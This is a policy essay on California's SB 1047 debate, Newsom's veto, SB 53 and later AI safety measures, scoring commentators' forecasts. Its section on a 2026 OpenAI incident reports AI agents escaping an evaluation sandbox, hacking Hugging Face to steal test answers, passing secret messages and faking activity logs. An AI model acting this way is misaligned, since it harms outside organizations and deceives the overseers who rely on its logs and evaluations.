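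Mowshowitz had a point, since a court would have had to ignore the word "comparable" to treat an offensive picture like a nerve-gas attack. But the reader's second prediction was also quite plausible, because the Governor would have appointed most of the Board and companies often follow official advice to avoid trouble. Mowshowitz had offered to bet on how judges would behave, while the reader was mainly worried about pressure that would never be tested in court.

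The amendments also removed many of the mechanisms in Ball's story, though an elected Attorney General and future legislators would still have felt the same political pressure. One of Ball's readers replied that these officials would feel that pressure even without SB 1047. Like Mowshowitz, the reader expected a law written after a scandal to be worse.

The bill told courts to compare a developer's safety plan with those of its competitors when judging whether it had taken "reasonable care". Ball praised this for making the standard clearer. Neil, a commenter on Aaronson's post, thought it would make every company copy the others, since matching the industry is a good defence in court. Any flaw in the shared plan would then affect them all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, answered that variety helps only if something selects the better plans, and that competition between AI companies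 favours the less careful ones. Neil had identified a real drawback of the bill, but it is hard to call it worse than letting companies have no plan at all.

### Should one state set rules for the whole country?

SB 1047 would have applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were based. Advanced AI is expensive to build and cheap to distribute, so a company will usually make one version that satisfies the strictest large market. Ball called this a "Sacramento Effect". California voters would in effect choose the rules for Texans, who could not vote California's legislators out.

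Supporters mostly agreed that Congress should act but did not believe it would. Aaronson argued that anyone serious about a problem should choose a real improvement over an ideal one that nobody is offering. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted Wiener as saying that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". His claim was nearly fair, since Kwon objected to the state enforcing the safety plans but did not identify any duty that would be wrong in a federal law.

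OpenAI's position looked weaker still when it backed AB 3211, another California bill, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. Mowshowitz pointed out that this bill would also have reached far beyond California. Kwon's position allowed for such a bill, since he had accepted that states could legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring. But if different state laws burden a national industry, different state laws on deepfakes do too.

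His argument about expertise was better. A court judging whether a company had tested properly for bioweapons might have needed knowledge that only federal agencies have, some of it secret. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to consider federal standards and by deferring to federal law, but it could not give a California judge access to federal specialists.

### How likely were the harms?

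Many of the other disagreements came down to this one. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the bill in a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) and did not change her mind after the amendments. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an opponent's essay, quotes her later statement that there was "little evidentiary basis for the bill". Ng called the harms hypothetical. Ball observed in October that people had not yet done anything particularly dangerous with open language models.

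Supporters relied on forecasts. Anthropic told Newsom that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, also backed the bill, calling it technically sound and "direly needed" on 15 August (Bengio, 2024, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*).

Aaronson argued that sceptics should not mind the bill either, because liability matters only if harm occurs, and people who think the harm impossible should expect to pay nothing. This is true of damages, but developers would have had to pay for plans, tests and audits even if no harm occurred. Another reader, Ilay, wanted legislators to wait until AI had done serious damage and they knew what kind. Aaronson asked whether governments should have left nuclear power unregulated until the first accident.

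Events have since weakened the claim that the risks were imaginary. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses three incidents from 2026 that raised questions about OpenAI's duty to report to European regulators. They involved Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models; RubyGems, a public repository of software packages; and a breach of an Australian government health portal. Such incidents are good evidence that AI can cause real security failures, but much weaker evidence about bioweapons or how often losses would reach $500 million.

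The prospect of AI escaping human control divided people even more. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, later suggested to Ball that someone's view of this risk might be the best single predictor of their views on AI governance. Ball thought it fairly unlikely that a superintelligent system would become humanity's enemy. Someone who shares that view will see less benefit in SB 1047, even if they agree with Mowshowitz about every clause.

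Ball and Mowshowitz were closer on disclosure. Ball said after the veto that publishing safety plans was "a good idea in general for the industry". In July 2025 he and Ramakrishnan, whom Mowshowitz had cited in the bill's defence, wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which recommended regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

### The opposite objection

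Other critics thought the amendments had ruined a good bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the changes "broke my heart". He regretted the loss of the new agency, the perjury penalty and the ability to sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster occurred, but he still wanted Newsom to sign.

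Some of these critics overestimated how much the bill had been weakened. Consumer Watchdog wrote that the Attorney General could now seek a court order only after a catastrophe. Brookings wrote that the state could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. Both were wrong, because that limit applied to fines but not to injunctions.

The thresholds were a more lasting weakness. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, points out that developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. A dangerous model could therefore have fallen below the thresholds and outside the law. An early version of the bill included a test to cover models of similar ability, and the article treats its removal as an example of politics "defanging" regulation. But legislators could not give opponents the fixed numbers they wanted without leaving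 this gap.

### How people received the guide and the bill

Aaronson recommended the guide to his readers, along with explainers from TechCrunch and Vox. Roth took his question about fine-tuning from the guide's summary and said he had not read the bill itself. So the guide helped people argue about the bill's text, but there is little evidence that it changed their minds. One of Aaronson's readers, Brooks, announced a change of mind but credited a comment by Aaronson about liability and the $100 million threshold.

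Readers of the guide also raised objections it had not fully answered. One noted that the bill excluded only information an ordinary person could find, and ordinary people cannot write good computer viruses. He feared that the law would block any capable coding model that users could trick into misbehaving, even if it did far more good than harm. He preferred requiring companies to fix their insecure software, and suggested exempting any cybersecurity task a human expert could already do.

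Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, supported the bill alongside Bengio. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it with Li and Ng. Musk said it was a "tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill. At least 113 current and former employees of AI companies signed a statement of support, some of them against their employers' official position.

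Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He liked the published safety plans and the clearer standard of care but still had doubts about injunctions, the auditing rules and the duties on computing clusters. Amodei described the final text as halfway between the original and what Anthropic had asked for. Mowshowitz thought the company had got at least three-quarters of its requests, weighted by importance.

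Poll results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When supporters wrote one with Ball, an opponent, 62 per cent of Californians backed the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. Its question described a new state agency, heavy fines for small startups and companies leaving California, and gave no arguments for the bill. The part about small startups was wrong, because the bill did not cover them. The joint question is much better evidence, since Ball had agreed that it was fair. But most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so the joint poll shows that they liked the idea when somebody explained it and gives little evidence of how much they cared.

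### Did opponents spread falsehoods knowingly?

In the guide, Mowshowitz accuses a16z and Meta of leading a "deliberate, intense and deeply dishonest campaign" to spread claims they knew were false. There is good evidence that opponents made false claims. Brookings documents several:

- Critics wrote that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill at that time required "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not require certainty.
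- Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Perjury requires a person to state something they know is false.
- The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned of severe penalties for new developers, though the bill covered only those with enormous budgets.
- a16z claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning whatever the training cost.

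The last claim was misleading but had some basis. Until 15 August, the bill had no minimum dollar threshold to protect people who fine-tuned a covered model, and Ball had made a more careful version of the same complaint.

Li's claim that a "kill switch" would devastate open models is also a borderline case. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown duty did not apply once a model had left its developer's control. Brookings found the text less clear. A June amendment limited the duty for derivatives to those under the developer's control, but set no such limit for "a covered model" itself. Legislators closed this gap in August, after Li's article. Mowshowitz writes that anyone who says open models cannot comply is either misinformed or lying. That is fair to people who repeated the claim later, but Li's reading of the text was defensible at the time.

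Mowshowitz offers no internal message or admission showing that a16z or Meta knew their claims were false. Wiener wrote to a16z and Y Combinator to explain the perjury clause, so either firm would have been at least careless to repeat the mistake afterwards. Both sides had financial interests in the outcome. Li had founded a startup with backing from a16z, which her article against the bill did not mention. Ball pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services. Hendrycks then announced that he would give up his stake.

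Even people arguing in good faith found the bill hard to read. Mowshowitz got several clauses wrong while working from the text, and so did Brookings in an article about other people's errors. Some opponents corrected their own side. When the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested on the podcast that the kill switch requirement would ban advanced open models, Ball told him that the drafters had removed the requirement for those models.

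Opponents, too, accused the other side of dishonesty. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* complains that the sponsors advertised the "elimination" of the Frontier Model Division while creating a Board of Frontier Models. The essay exaggerates when it calls this a mere change of name. The Board would have kept some of the Division's influence, but it would not have collected companies' safety paperwork.

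The charge of lying is weakest against Meta. In the letter, Sherman predicted harm to open models and startups and complained about missing standards. These were forecasts and opinions, all of which a person could sincerely hold.

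## Newsom's veto and how the guide's forecasts have fared

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought the state might have to act without Congress. But he objected to how the bill determined what to regulate.

### Newsom's reasons

SB 1047 used the cost and computing power of training to decide which models to cover. Newsom thought these were poor measures of risk because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and he warned that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill's requirements didn't depend on where a system was used. A large model that answered customers' questions would have had to meet strict standards, while a small one that helped run a power grid would have faced none. He wanted rules based on evidence about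 how AI was developing, and mentioned work already under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies.

Mowshowitz reprinted the veto message with his replies and did not believe that the reasons it gave were the real ones. Weeks earlier, Newsom had worried that the bill would have a "chilling effect" on small developers, and now he complained that it left them out. Mowshowitz was sure that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill. He suspected that Newsom feared for the industry, gave in to lobbying or was thinking of a presidential campaign. Ball was the only person he found who took even part of Newsom's explanation at face value.

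Newsom's later decisions support Mowshowitz on size. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and applied most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. Yet according to the law's own findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Leaving out small models was therefore as good a reason to veto SB 53 as it was to veto SB 1047. Newsom was more consistent about wanting evidence, since he commissioned an expert report and then signed a law that drew on it. SB 53 also required much less of developers, so he probably objected more to how much SB 1047 required than to how few companies it covered.

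### Regulating models or regulating uses

Mowshowitz took the message to mean that Newsom would rather regulate what people use AI for (use-based regulation) than how developers build and release powerful models (model-based regulation).

There is a good case for regulating uses. A developer cannot know everywhere its model will end up, but a hospital knows its patients and usually has a regulator that understands medicine. Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz considers one of the smarter advocates of this approach, argues that safety is not a property of a model. Size thresholds also go out of date, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one. One commentator Mowshowitz quotes expected dangerous abilities to spread to small models this way.

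These arguments are most persuasive when a known, law-abiding organization is using the AI. One bill Newsom signed in 2024 requires health insurers to consider each patient's own medical history when they use AI to review treatment. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay, the harm to the patient is the same no matter how much computing was used to train the model.

However, a terrorist will ignore rules about permitted uses, and Mowshowitz points out that nobody can enforce them on a model that anyone can download. A model that acts on its own may also do harm that no user wanted. The OpenAI incident of 2026, described below, happened during a test inside the company, so rules for customers would not have helped.

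Mowshowitz goes further, saying that use-based rules do "essentially nothing" about existential risk. Such rules could still reduce some of the critical harms that SB 1047 covers. A state could require power companies to keep human operators in control of the grid and to fix insecure software, which would limit the damage from any model, including small and foreign ones that the bill doesn't cover.

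He also expected use-based rules to be more burdensome. He predicted an ever-growing list of vague and absolute demands, like those he sees in the EU's AI Act, that would fall on the startups and academics SB 1047 had exempted. Ball shared this fear, and noted that companies bidding for California state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI. AB 2013, another law Newsom signed in 2024, reaches small developers because it has no size threshold. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, or substantially modifies one, has to publish a summary of its training data, and open models get no exemption. But writing a summary is a modest burden, and AB 2013 regulates developers rather than uses, so it is weak evidence of how burdensome use-based rules would be.

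A state can have both kinds of rules, because they deal with different harms. Newsom's argument works against relying on SB 1047 alone, which nobody had proposed.

### What share prices can show

Mowshowitz tried to test the opponents' economic warnings with market prices. On 17 September 2024, after Newsom's remark about a chilling effect, the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 per cent on Polymarket, a betting site. If investors had thought the bill would badly damage AI, shares in Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training large models, should have risen. They barely moved that day or on the first trading day after the veto. Mowshowitz concluded that the bill could not have had a substantial effect on the wider industry.

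The test can detect only a very large effect. Suppose investors expected the bill to cut Nvidia's value by 5 per cent if it became law. A fall of 26 percentage points in the chance of it becoming law should then raise the share price by 0.26 × 5, or 1.3 per cent. Nvidia's shares often moved by 2 or 3 per cent a day in 2024, so nobody could have picked out such a rise on a chart. If investors had expected a loss of 20 per cent, the rise would have been 5.2 per cent and much easier to see.

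Ball also suggested that a veto was already obvious and that share prices reflected it. Mowshowitz asked why, in that case, nobody had taken the free money on Polymarket. This is a fair reply, but Ball suspected that the betting market had too few traders to be reliable. If professional investors had put the chance of Newsom signing the bill at 10 per cent all along, they had little reason to revalue the shares on 17 September. The market's reaction after the veto is even harder to interpret, because investors were also worried about damage to quartz supplies from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which chipmakers depend on.

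The test is also weaker because the bill covered few companies. If a company worth $1 trillion spent $100 million on compliance, that would be only 0.01 per cent of its value. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and neither did the startups and university laboratories that used open models. The test is therefore decent evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would wreck the AI industry, but it gives almost no evidence about the more serious worry that Meta would have published fewer models.

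### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, would help lead work on new rules with Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Mowshowitz saw Li's role as a sign that Newsom would regulate uses of AI. But the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), dealt with developers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes its conclusion that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must check companies' claims.

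Wiener rewrote SB 53, a new bill, to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025. Legislators then weakened it by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

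| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Published plans | Redacted safety plan and audit report | Safety framework, and a report on each released model |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, for a narrower list of events |
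| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
| Customer checks | Required of large computing clusters | None |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, which the state could enforce | No new liability for harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30%, but only after harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Some employees, but no contractors |

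SB 53 is weaker on most of these subjects. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been just over $10 million even for the cheapest covered model. According to Fortune, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called SB 53 a step forward but thought its penalties were weak. Andreessen Horowitz still warned that SB 53 could squeeze out startups, although the Carnegie Endowment reported that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold.

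SB 53 goes further in two ways, though. According to a release from Senator Scott Wiener, it requires companies to disclose their risk evaluations, in redacted form, as well as their plans. SB 1047 would not have made the evaluations public. SB 53 also lets the Attorney General seek a penalty from a company that breaks the rules, even if no one has been hurt. Under SB 1047, the state could only have asked for a court order in that case, unless the danger was imminent.

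### The OpenAI incident

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was seriously tested that summer. OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without supervision. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that between June and July, agents used a software flaw to reach the internet without permission, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

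Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Reuters also linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website.

None of this led to a mandatory report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold". The law requires reports only for a short list of incidents, such as deaths, injuries and dangerous deception by a model, and only if they happen outside an evaluation. The agents had deceived OpenAI, but during a test, and nobody was physically hurt.

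The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and from the outside researchers it let in, who came from METR and Redwood Research. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded. If the law had required OpenAI to hire an auditor, that auditor would have been in a better position to refuse such terms.

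On 21 August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed a narrow rule, covering conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

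### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. In February he had said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), so he seems to have changed his mind over the summer about how much the narrower law left out.

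Any answer is hypothetical, because SB 1047 never became law. Its definition of a safety incident included a covered model acting on its own in ways a user had not requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. The agents' behaviour fits both descriptions if the models were expensive enough to be covered, which is very likely. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 made no exception for evaluations in its definition.

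However, the event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparable. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing test answers did not increase that risk, and that the incident only revealed a risk that already existed. The state could have replied that having hundreds of agents loose on the internet, able to hack and hiding their activity, was itself dangerous. The state has the better argument, so SB 1047 would probably have required a report.

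That falls well short of preventing the attack. The bill would have required suitable cybersecurity before training, and yearly audits from 2026, but the first audit might not have taken place by June, and a careful auditor could have missed the flaw. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode AI, was more cautious than Wiener, saying that the state could have started building up mandatory audits and other precautions earlier if SB 1047 had been in force.

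Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that its drafters had designed it to be updated. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still wanted a federal law.

### California's response

On 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported, Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment of AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for outside organizations to assess AI systems and models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither restores SB 1047's yearly audit, because they regulate assessors without requiring developers to hire one.

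Nine days later Newsom issued an order "reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years ago", as Kuang (2026) put it in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told state officials to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. They had to consider placing independent assessors inside AI laboratories, having outsiders verify safety plans, requiring a "kill switch" and widening the definition of a reportable incident. The order itself placed no duties on AI companies.

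The resulting recommendations go well beyond SB 1047. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four main proposals:

- The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent experts would test models during training, development and deployment.
- The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.
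- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own tests and required the Attorney General to persuade a judge before stopping a release. Newsom's AI safety recommendations still need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

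The Governor of California contrasted these mandatory rules with the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington.

### Scoring the forecasts

Mowshowitz made some of his forecasts in the guide and others just after the veto.

Mowshowitz predicted that SB 1047 was probably the best-written and lightest-touch bill California would ever get. SB 53 proved him wrong about the light touch within a year. The California Legislature's own analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch. It is less clear whether SB 1047 was better written. Its definition of an incident would have suited the events of 2026 better, but it also had the drafting faults described earlier, including the gap in its definition of a derivative model.

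**A veto would not lead to a better bill.** When a commentator predicted that SB 1047 would come back stronger, Mowshowitz replied that it would come back "wrong". Its successor, SB 53, was weaker but still aimed at the models he wanted to regulate. By his standards, SB 53 is worse overall, because it has no audits and officials learned of the year's most important incident without any report under the law, though its rules on publishing risk evaluations are better. His forecast has been mostly right so far, but a law based on the November proposals could change that in 2027.

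Mowshowitz's least accurate forecast was that **use-based rules would follow**. Some did. In 2025 Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, though EPIC notes that he vetoed a stricter one. In March 2026 he ordered tougher standards for AI companies that sell to the state, and R Street's *California's AI Contradiction* criticized the order for lacking the evidence he had demanded in his veto message. But Mowshowitz had feared something like the EU's AI Act in place of rules on frontier models, and that did not happen. MultiState (2025) counted 33 broad consumer-protection bills on AI across the states that year and only a dozen on AI safety. The broad bills stalled, however, and Colorado delayed the law that many of them resembled, while frontier safety made what MultiState called "a spectacular comeback".

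**Mowshowitz suggested that incidents or stronger models might change Newsom's mind, and they did.** The September order cites AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons. Mowshowitz deserves only modest credit, because he offered this as one of several possibilities and was thinking mainly of the following year. Newsom had also partly changed his position before any of these incidents, when he signed SB 53.

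**A crisis would bring harsher law.** The evidence points this way but is incomplete. The hacks alarmed people but were far less serious than the catastrophe Mowshowitz had in mind, and the only new statutes so far, SB 813 and AB 1405, are mild. The November proposals are much harsher than the bill Newsom vetoed. Officials also produced them in a hurry, as Mowshowitz had predicted. The order gave them 59 days, while legislators had worked on SB 1047 for more than six months. Wiener, who knows the subject better than anyone else in the Legislature, will not be there to turn the proposals into law. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported that he won a seat in Congress in November.
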